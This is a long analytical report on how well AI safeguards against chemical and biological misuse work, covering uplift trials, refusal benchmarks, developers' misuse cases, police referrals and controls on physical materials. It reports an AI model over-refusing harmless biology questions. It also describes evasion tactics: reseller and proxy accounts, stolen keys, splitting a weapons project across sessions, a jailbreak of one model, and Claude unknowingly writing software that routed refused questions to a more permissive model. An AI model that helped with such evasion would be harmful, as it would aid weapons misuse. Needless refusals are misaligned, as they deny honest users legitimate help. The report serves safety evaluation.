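*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covered all four CBRN domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked people with limited scientific training to write attack plans. Some had a language model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts graded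 the plans without knowing which tools each participant had used.

The experts sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction. But when Gupta and colleagues compared the plans with those written using a search engine, they could confirm a material improvement only in the radiological domain. Developers who test only a model's answers would miss that the answers can evidently be very good without improving the user's plan much more than a search engine would.

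*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes the smallest of the new trials. Ten people planned a hypothetical biology protocol with the AI model Beam, and ten did so with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial couldn't measure uplift because it had no group working without a model. The low scores do suggest that these novices were far from a workable plan. They provide much less evidence about more skilled users or the occasional novice who did score.

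### What developers concluded, and their critics

Developers reached more worrying conclusions about their own models in their 2026 assessments, which *BioTIER* summarizes. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but did not conclude that it would help experts pursue novel ones. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN risks but still took precautions.

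These judgements conflict with the laboratory trial less than they seem to. The trial measured an average over 153 ordinary people using older models, while a developer has to consider the few most capable people among millions of users. "Could plausibly" is also a much weaker claim than "does on average". A company can reasonably restrict a model because it can't rule out the danger, as long as it doesn't present this as proof that the danger exists.

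Outside critics have mostly objected to the quality of the evidence. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (June 2025) reviewed eight developers and found that many of their tests were question sets on which models already scored close to the maximum, while others came with too little detail to interpret. For one trial, Anthropic had set a threshold of five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and the company hadn't explained how its scale worked. Ho and Berg also pointed out that developers have an incentive to under-report danger, since finding it means more safety work.

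Ho and Berg still thought that Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could neither show nor rule out that the model would enable an amateur. They wanted physical trials to settle the question. Hong and colleagues ran one that summer, but it settled the question only for models that developers have since replaced.

Gupta and colleagues object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's assessments rely on expert opinion, without control groups, random assignment or statistical thresholds set in advance. Amazon competes with both companies, but readers can easily check the complaint against what the two companies publish. It applies less to some of OpenAI's other work. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI trial with 100 participants that compared GPT-4 with the internet and found at most a mild, non-significant benefit.

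The question sets are still of some use. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. Models have also corrected earlier mistakes, so uplift has likely grown since mid-2025. Nobody knows by how much, and the next laboratory trial's results will also be dated by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026.

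### Sorting permitted questions from restricted ones

A filter that withholds valuable help is only as good as its aim. *BioTIER* tests this with 542 questions, all written by 15 specialists with doctorates. They fall into three groups:

- 249 questions about the small body of knowledge most likely to help cause a catastrophe, which a model should refuse to answer for everyone
- 149 questions about dual-use research, which a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers
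- 144 questions about harmless biology, including some that come close to a dangerous subject, which a model should always answer

Ruth Doyle's questions about engineering viruses for gene therapy could fall into the dual-use group. A public model that refused them would score well, even though Doyle is honest, because under the test's assumptions she can get her answers through a trusted access programme.

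The researchers asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. Refusal rates on the two restricted groups of questions ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it also answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, the lowest share of any model. Most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions that the Claude models refused were mainly close to a dangerous subject, so an ordinary biology student would be refused far less often than the 76.3% figure suggests, while a virologist might be refused more often.

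A single subject, which the researchers don't identify for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the restricted questions that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that subject. Repeated chances to notice a restricted question don't help if a model consistently misses the subject.

Other developers' choices also matter. The least restrictive model, an open-weight one, answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and no open-weight model refused even half of them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability, and concludes that strong safeguards on a few models offer little practical security while capable, permissive alternatives are freely available. This conclusion may be too pessimistic,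 because *BioTIER* records whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is right, and the transcripts from the 2025 trial show how far a confident wrong answer can set a novice back.

### Why the scores change

The researchers retested four of the models on 2 July 2026 with the same questions and grading, and three had changed considerably within weeks.

| Model | Restricted questions refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
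|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

SecureBio says such changes can appear from one day to the next, and attributes them to developers adjusting the safeguards around a model without changing the model's name. The clearest case is Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May, none of its refusals came from a separate filter in Google's API, but in July nearly all of them did. Its answers to the harmless questions hardly changed, so at least in this test Google made the model considerably safer with almost no effect on honest users.

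A published score is therefore reliable only for the date it was measured. A hospital or university that approved GPT-5.5 in May because of its refusals would have been using a noticeably more permissive system by July, perhaps without being told.

### Error rates of the classifiers themselves

*BioTIER* measures the whole system users meet. A refusal may come from the model's own training or from a separate safety classifier, so the scores don't give the classifier's error rate. Anthropic's figure of an 85% cut in biology fallbacks doesn't give it either. That figure shows that the earlier filter stopped many requests the company now lets through, but not how many of the remaining flags are mistaken or how many dangerous requests pass. GPT-4's error rates as a misuse detector come from general prompts, not from requests near the border between vaccine research and weapons work, where mistakes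 are more likely.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) separates the protection that a provider builds into its service from filters that somebody else adds afterwards. On its score for selectivity, the provider's safeguards on a Claude Opus model accounted for 55.3 points. Additional filters lowered the score by 4.3 points in one run and did not change it in another. The two runs shared the same measurement of the provider's safeguards, so they are not fully independent. Still, they support the suspicion that a second filter catches little more when it screens the same text as the first.

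Users' own reports made the safeguards of 2025 look weaker. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models. These were impressions, mostly of models released before Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4. Still, a person with hours to spend tests safeguards harder than a single question does, and *BioTIER* doesn't include long conversations, languages other than English or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

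### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments includes a legitimacy check, so they can't show how often a reviewer approves an impostor or turns away an honest scientist from an unfamiliar institution. *BioTIER* sets aside 149 questions for verified researchers, but the published results come from models' default behaviour, so they don't show whether those researchers get answers.

Trained scientists have taken part in some written tests, including OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, in which half of the 100 participants were experts with doctorates. But the laboratory trial recruited only novices, so it didn't measure how much AI would help a skilled insider with practical work. Only Gupta and colleagues' trial covers chemistry, and it tested only written plans.

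The experiments also test each safeguard alone. The hospital staff had no second records system, the novices in the laboratory had no filter to get past, and *BioTIER* has no user who might be deterred by a warning. A real attacker who is refused may give up, rephrase the question, apply for access under a false name or try another model. How well the safeguards work together depends on how often each of these happens.

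A developer could test more of the process by hiring people to apply for access with invented but plausible credentials. Those it approved would spend several weeks on a harmless project designed to look suspicious in the log. Without telling reviewers which accounts were part of the test, the developer could measure how many testers it approved, how many its monitoring flagged and how long reviewers took to act.

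## What company records and criminal cases show

None of the experiments involved a real attacker. AI developers have records of people who tried to get forbidden help, and police and court files describe a few who went on to commit violence. But developers publish only some of what they detect, and a criminal case starts only when somebody notices a crime.

### Attempts that developers have made public

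In July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, beginning in summer 2025. Most of the questions concerned poisons, and experts later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate" (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI banned the users but didn't tell the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers such cases to the police when it sees a credible, real-world danger. It had no legal duty to report them, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

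The audit trail detected these users only after ChatGPT had answered them. Nobody has published how many of them had the means or the wish to poison anyone. A group of that size probably included thriller writers and curious teenagers as well as people with a victim in mind.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much more detail. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five in biology. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its services to develop biological weapons.

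| Research | What the safety classifier did | What the user got from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models | Weeks of mostly clerical help from Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let it through, given its focus on weakening the virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
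| Venom molecules for painkillers and other drugs | Let most of it through | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through | Design work, and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

The chikungunya investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a single request. Anthropic's investigators looked further because the applicants planned to do the research at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The request would normally have gone through a service with zero data retention, which would have left the investigators with much less evidence.

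Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In all five cases, the scientists used Claude from an unsupported country, a breach that is easier to prove than intent to harm. Anthropic gave this breach as its reason for the bans in the two toxin projects. The cases are therefore better evidence that Anthropic can catch people who hide their location than that it can recognise a weapons project.

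Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The toxin projects support this, because the classifier couldn't distinguish medical work from weapons work when the same research might lead to either. But these users were working scientists, some at credible institutions with real projects, and could have passed many of a trusted access programme's checks. A reviewer might have had to reject them because of their country or their laboratory's military ties.

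Anthropic also describes six cases of work on conventional weapons or their supply, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but missed others, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work over many sessions. Within hours of a rocket test that apparently failed, the group asked Claude to work out why. The company's records therefore contained evidence of a weapons test. Governments and United Nations panels usually have to piece such evidence together from recovered hardware and public sources.

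Anthropic has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives. None of the seven areas of misuse in its report is specifically chemical, radiological or nuclear, although the report includes toxins under biology. Perhaps nobody attempted such misuse, or Anthropic missed the attempts or chose not to publish them.

The company shared its chikungunya findings with governments and the other AI developers affected. But it passes on such findings only "when relevant", according to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page about its team's work, so a published case may not have reached the police.

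### The missing totals

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. It doesn't say how many accounts it closed over biology. The closest figure it gives is from a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether any referrals involved chemicals or biology.

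Developers can produce exact figures when the law requires reporting. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children between January and June 2026. It also received 794 government requests for user data in that period, up from 309 in the previous six months. Police are evidently asking for chat records more often, but these requests cover every kind of crime.

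The published cases probably overrepresent clumsy offenders. Anthropic says that openly stated malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated user, because skilled ones can make their requests look medical. The number of cases also depends on how hard a developer looks, so a company that hires more investigators will find more misuse even if its users' behavior doesn't change.

Anthropic also has an interest in how readers interpret its cases. It cites them to argue that developers need to retain data to detect misuse, and it published this argument in the same month it announced a replacement for its unpopular retention rule. Even if the cases are accurate, Anthropic may have chosen the ones that best support its policy.

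### False accounts and stolen keys

The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of Anthropic's bans, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers also kept reaching Claude through partner services with zero data retention.

Such platforms rely on resellers, who pass on access to people the developer doesn't know. In the orthopoxvirus case, one reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Reselling damages an audit trail by making many customers look like one user, and it can also scatter one person's project over several accounts.

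The largest frauds Anthropic describes were commercial and involved distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says proxy services gave Chinese AI companies access to Claude by creating thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. It attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, whose campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, used a network of 5,380 accounts.

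When someone uses a stolen key, the log records their activity under an innocent customer's name. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, a thief used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A biology company's key could be even more valuable to a thief if the company had access to a restricted model.

These were failures of the checks on ordinary accounts. Anthropic hasn't seen any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor Mythos Preview, which are open only to vetted users. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse it found involved a Fable or Mythos model. Vetting may explain the lack of Mythos cases, but Mythos 5 came out in June, had few users and was unavailable for part of the summer, so Anthropic would have found few cases by the end of August even if the vetting had been poor.

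### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving them to any foreign national. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind.

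The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that demonstration. The company considered the bypass minor.

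White House adviser David Sacks gave a different account, which IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The two sides had no agreed scale for judging how serious the weakness was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four questions:

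- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily people can find it

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic on the model, according to Fortune (2026).

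Nothing in Anthropic's account of the weakness concerned biology, but biologists lost access to the models along with everyone else. A developer can enforce only the distinctions it can check, so a rule about foreigners ended up applying to all users. If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown also did little to prevent the misuse Amazon had demonstrated, because Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 remained available and could be misused in the same way.

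### Records that helped after the event

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. In May 2025, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four others. He too had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Federal investigators cited records of his chats in a complaint against a man they accused of supplying him with materials. The accused man died in custody before a trial.

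In both cases, the chat records helped investigators reconstruct the planning after the attackers had died. The threat of prosecution could hardly have deterred the men if they expected to die. The records also don't show that AI made either attack possible, since both men could have looked for similar information elsewhere.

A suspected poisoning in North Carolina shows that chat records may not be enough to sustain a prosecution. PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that a man in Charlotte became severely ill in July 2025 after consuming drinks at home. He later found his wife's handwritten list of drugs, which included reminders to clear her conversations and log out of ChatGPT. He took it to the police, who found records of her asking ChatGPT about lethal drug combinations. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder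 but dropped the case in April 2026. They couldn't prove an overt act, and investigators lacked preserved physical evidence and medical documentation.

The conversations recorded her questions but couldn't establish what was in the drinks. The police learned of them through the husband, not from OpenAI.

In November 2026, the husband sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the plot and helped to plan and conceal it. He also accuses the company of putting engagement before safety, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. These are one side's claims in a new lawsuit. ChatGPT's logged answers will probably matter more in this case than they did in the criminal one.

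### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself. She used guns, not dangerous materials, but the case is the best-documented example of an AI developer deciding whether to call the police.

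In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and the company passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

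OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government told SeekYourSounds that OpenAI also met provincial officials the day after the attack, in a meeting arranged beforehand, and didn't mention its concerns about the attacker. She had also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, even though it has a system for recognising people it has banned.

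Misuse monitoring often fails because a flag comes too late, but in this case the software and the reviewers flagged her eight months before the attack. The company made the wrong decision with the information it had. She also still had access to ChatGPT after the ban. Survivors and victims' families argue that a police visit in 2025 could have prevented the attack, though nobody can know whether it would have. Families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

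OpenAI said it set a high threshold for referrals to police because too many could distress people when officers arrive at their door. A lower threshold would also mean more visits to homes where nobody had planned any harm.

### When OpenAI now calls the police

OpenAI had already begun loosening its referral rules before the shooting. The new criteria no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary said OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning offenders.

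OpenAI set out the whole process in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Software flags an account, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Banned users can appeal.

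This remains a company policy, which OpenAI can change at any time. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report.

A Florida case went differently from Tumbler Ridge. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages turned into threats to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, and police arrested him that month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

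The police had evidence beyond his conversations with ChatGPT, because the woman had kept threatening messages he sent her. Prosecutors in North Carolina lacked this kind of supporting evidence. OpenAI's file contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so officers could not see whether the model had discouraged or helped him. Some of what he wrote may have been untrue, since he told ChatGPT he had bought several guns but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

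| Case | What the developer did beforehand | What the record achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | No publicly known action | Helped police reconstruct the planning |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | No publicly known action | Helped police reconstruct the planning and supported a complaint against an alleged supplier |
| North Carolina, July 2025 | No publicly known action | Supported charges that prosecutors later dropped |
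| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Banned one account but didn't tell police | Gave a warning eight months early that never reached the police |
| Florida, spring 2026 | Told the FBI | Led to an arrest before any attack |
| Chikungunya research, May 2026 | Blocked the request, banned accounts and told governments | Exposed a network whose operator returned within days |

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be imminent suits a man who threatens to shoot someone by the end of the month better than it suits cases in biology and chemistry. A novice who wants to make a toxin may be months away from succeeding, so the case could fail the test when the police would have the most opportunity to intervene. The people who asked ChatGPT about poisons in 2025 may have been considered dangerous enough to ban but not close enough to an attack to report. A separate rule for biological and chemical weapons could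 give more weight to the user's skills and any attempt to obtain materials, and less to how soon an attack might happen.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced further measures that apply before a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which somebody is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, even when their questions look harmless. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. A breakdown of referrals by type of threat would make the report far more useful for judging biological and chemical safeguards.

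### Help outside any log

The chikungunya platform also shows how an attacker can respond to refusals by switching to another model. Its developer added software that sent biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude was likely to refuse them. Claude wrote much of this software because the developer presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The competitor could at least have logged the questions, but no model developer can log the use of an open-weight model on a user's own computers. One group in China that used Claude to build electronic-warfare software was already running its own model beside Claude on an internal network.

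How much help such users give up depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. SecureBio estimates a lag of about four months, which would put open-weight models level with Fable 5 by around October 2026. That estimate is for general capability. The lag in practical biology may be longer or shorter, and nobody has measured it in a laboratory trial of open-weight models. The *BioTIER* tests found that open-weight models refuse far less than the strictest hosted ones.

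Distillation could narrow the gap in capability further. Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous biological abilities, even if few of those answers concern biology, but doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards. Several of the companies Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the weights of their models. Because Anthropic is describing its competitors, an independent test of the claim would be valuable.

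The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some of the riskiest specialised biology tools are freely available. But these tools mostly require some training in biology, so they are more useful to a skilled outsider or a state programme than to a novice.

Novices may be slower to leave the large hosted services. The hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons could have downloaded a model that kept no log. Instead, they used a service where OpenAI could read their questions and close their accounts. OpenAI can't count the people who did download a model, but its records suggest that a sizeable number of would-be misusers, at least among the less careful, still use services that the developer can monitor.

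## What controls on physical materials have achieved

Governments were vetting people who handle dangerous materials, and keeping records of them, long before AI developers began vetting users. Some of these controls started in one state before another, or changed abruptly, so researchers could compare places and years to see what difference the controls made.

### Pathogens and toxins on a government list

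The United States keeps a list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The list includes Ebola virus, ricin and the bacteria that cause anthrax. Laboratories may hold select agents only under a programme that the country's public health and agriculture agencies have run together since 2003.

Suppose Ruth Doyle's vaccine project needed a virus on the list. Her university would have to register the virus, the rooms, the planned work and everyone with access, and inspectors would visit before the virus arrived. Doyle would also need to pass a background check. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes how a university official submits her name, she fills in a form and gives her fingerprints, and an FBI unit searches electronic records for anything that legally bars her, such as a serious criminal conviction.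 The approval lasts three years. The university must keep an inventory, ask permission before each transfer and immediately report any theft, loss or release, including an accident that exposes a worker.

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals for access to select agents and refused 18 people. Seven of those refused were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. At the end of the year, 8,902 people at 230 institutions had approval. CDC figures from December 2008 show a similar refusal rate, with 158 refusals in 28,593 checks. Of 51 appeals against those early refusals, 21 succeeded, so some of the refusals were mistakes. None of the four appeals in 2024 succeeded.

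Nobody was refused in 2024 over a suspected plan to misuse a pathogen. The check finds people whom the law disqualifies, a standard that is clearer than good intentions and easier to apply consistently. Its results can't show how many dangerous people the rules kept out, because people with convictions may never apply and anyone with bad intentions but no record will pass.

Laboratories reported no thefts to the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024. They reported nine losses, but one laboratory found its missing material and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. The program also recorded no thefts in 2023, and attributed all eight losses that year to record-keeping. *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*, by the advocacy group Judicial Watch, quotes an official report of eight losses in 2018, none of which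 the FBI linked to a crime.

Accidents are far more common. Laboratories reported 193 releases in 2018, 215 in 2023 and 273 in 2024. The rise could mean more accidents or more diligent reporting. One worker became ill in 2023 and nobody did in 2024. Of the 273 reports in 2024, 190 came from laboratories outside the programme, such as hospital laboratories that handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it.

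A year or two without a theft is weak evidence that thefts are very rare. If thefts happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when:

r ≈ 3 / T

Two years without a theft are compatible with a true average of up to about 1.5 thefts a year. Even twenty years without one would be compatible with an average of about one every seven years.

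That calculation assumes laboratories notice every theft, but an inventory of living organisms can miss one. Someone could take a tiny amount of a culture and grow more without any vial going missing. Inventories can also omit material. In 2014, workers on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus that had been forgotten in a storage room for decades.

The programme is hard to judge mainly because it has no comparison group. Every US laboratory that keeps these agents must register, and deliberate misuse was already very rare before the programme began. The record is consistent with rules that prevent theft and with rules that mostly create paperwork in laboratories where nobody wanted to steal anything.

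### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 became ill. Federal rules then covered transfers of listed pathogens between laboratories. They didn't require laboratories to register the stocks they already held, or require the FBI to check laboratory staff.

Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters used the ordinary records of laboratories that worked with anthrax. The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had electronic records of who entered its containment rooms. It also had scientists' notebooks and a handwritten record of what people had taken from a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the same anthrax strain from laboratories and tested them for four genetic variants found in the spores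 from the letters. Eight samples had all four variants, and the FBI traced all eight to the flask.

More than 100 people had access to spores from that flask, so genetics alone could not identify the sender. The entry records drew attention to Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist in charge of the flask, because they showed that he had spent unusually long evenings in the containment rooms shortly before the letters were posted. The FBI was not satisfied with his explanation. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In 2010, the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that he had acted alone.

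The National Research Council reviewed the FBI's scientific work in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. The same variants might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not fully explored that possibility. The Justice Department replied that its case had never rested on the science alone. Because Ivins died before a trial, no court tested either argument.

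The entry records showed when Ivins entered the rooms but not what he did there, and colleagues said he often kept odd hours. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute. The government paid about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he was an insider who had custody of the material and the expertise and permission to work with it. Investigators who rely on an organisation's experts also risk relying on the offender. Ivins examined one of the letters for the FBI early in the investigation, and the FBI believed he later gave it a misleading sample from his own flask.

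A check of criminal records probably wouldn't have stopped Ivins. A panel of behavioural experts who read his medical files concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. According to the National Select Agent Registry's *Security Risk Assessment FAQ's*, US institutions that hold the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse must now run a suitability assessment programme for people with access, in addition to the FBI check. An institution can learn of changes in a person that don't appear in any database if colleagues are willing to report them.

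Investigators took almost seven years to reach the point where they were ready to charge someone. They used entry records from 2001 and the history of a flask that Ivins had started in 1997. A developer that deleted conversations after 30 days, or flagged ones after two years, would have had nothing left to give them. Keeping every conversation for a decade would be hard to justify, but a developer could keep a minimal record for its most restricted biology tier, such as who had access and when, for much longer than the conversations.

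### What happened when pharmacies kept a log

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines, was the main ingredient used by most small illegal methamphetamine laboratories in the United States. In 2004, states began to limit how much a customer could buy. Most also required shops to check identification, and many required them to log each sale. A federal law extended similar rules nationwide in 2006.

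Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the fact that 35 states had introduced their rules at different times. Their model was:

Y_st = β × Law_st + α_s + γ_t + error

Y_st is the number of laboratories that police discovered in state s in month t, and Law_st is 1 when the state's law is in force and 0 before. α_s accounts for lasting differences between states, and γ_t accounts for changes that affect every state in the same month. β is the estimated effect of the law after these adjustments. For example, if discoveries fell from 14 to 8 a month in a state with a new law, and from 14 to 13 in states without one, the estimated effect would be a fall of 5 a month, which is the first state's fall of 6 minus the fall of 1 elsewhere.

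The laws reduced discoveries of methamphetamine labs by 36%, or about 5 a month in each state from an average of 13.9. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the capacity to produce methamphetamine within a state fell by about a quarter. But the drug didn't become more expensive or less pure. Arrests and positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients didn't change significantly either. People could apparently buy methamphetamine made elsewhere, particularly in Mexico.

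These figures include only the laboratories that police found, which is their main problem. Some officers visited people whose names kept appearing in the sales logs, which may have made the remaining laboratories easier to find. If so, the true fall was larger than 36%. *The association of controlling pseudoephedrine availability* reports that weekly methamphetamine-related visits to one emergency department fell from 18.0 to 11.3 after sales limits began. This suggests that the limits also reduced use, but the study only compared a single hospital before and after the change, so a wider decline in that period could explain the result.

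The fall in small laboratories was temporary in much of the country. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, shows that police recorded over 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, about 7,000 in 2007 and more than 15,000 in 2010. Numbers stayed low in the West but rose sharply in the South and Midwest. Officials blamed the rise on a simpler way of producing small amounts and on smurfing, in which a group of people each buy the legal maximum and pool their purchases.

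Some states then replaced paper logs with a shared electronic system that checks a customer's earlier purchases and blocks any sale over the limit. In 2011, the system blocked the sale of more than 480,000 boxes in 11 states. But incidents in Kentucky, which adopted electronic tracking in 2008, rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. Police in Tennessee found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system had blocked only one of their purchases.

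An AI developer could easily mistake a large number of blocked requests for success. The pharmacies did block sales, but mostly to people who used their own names, while organised buyers stayed under the limit. The same could happen with a limit on sensitive biology questions per account, since Anthropic has found single operations with thousands of accounts.

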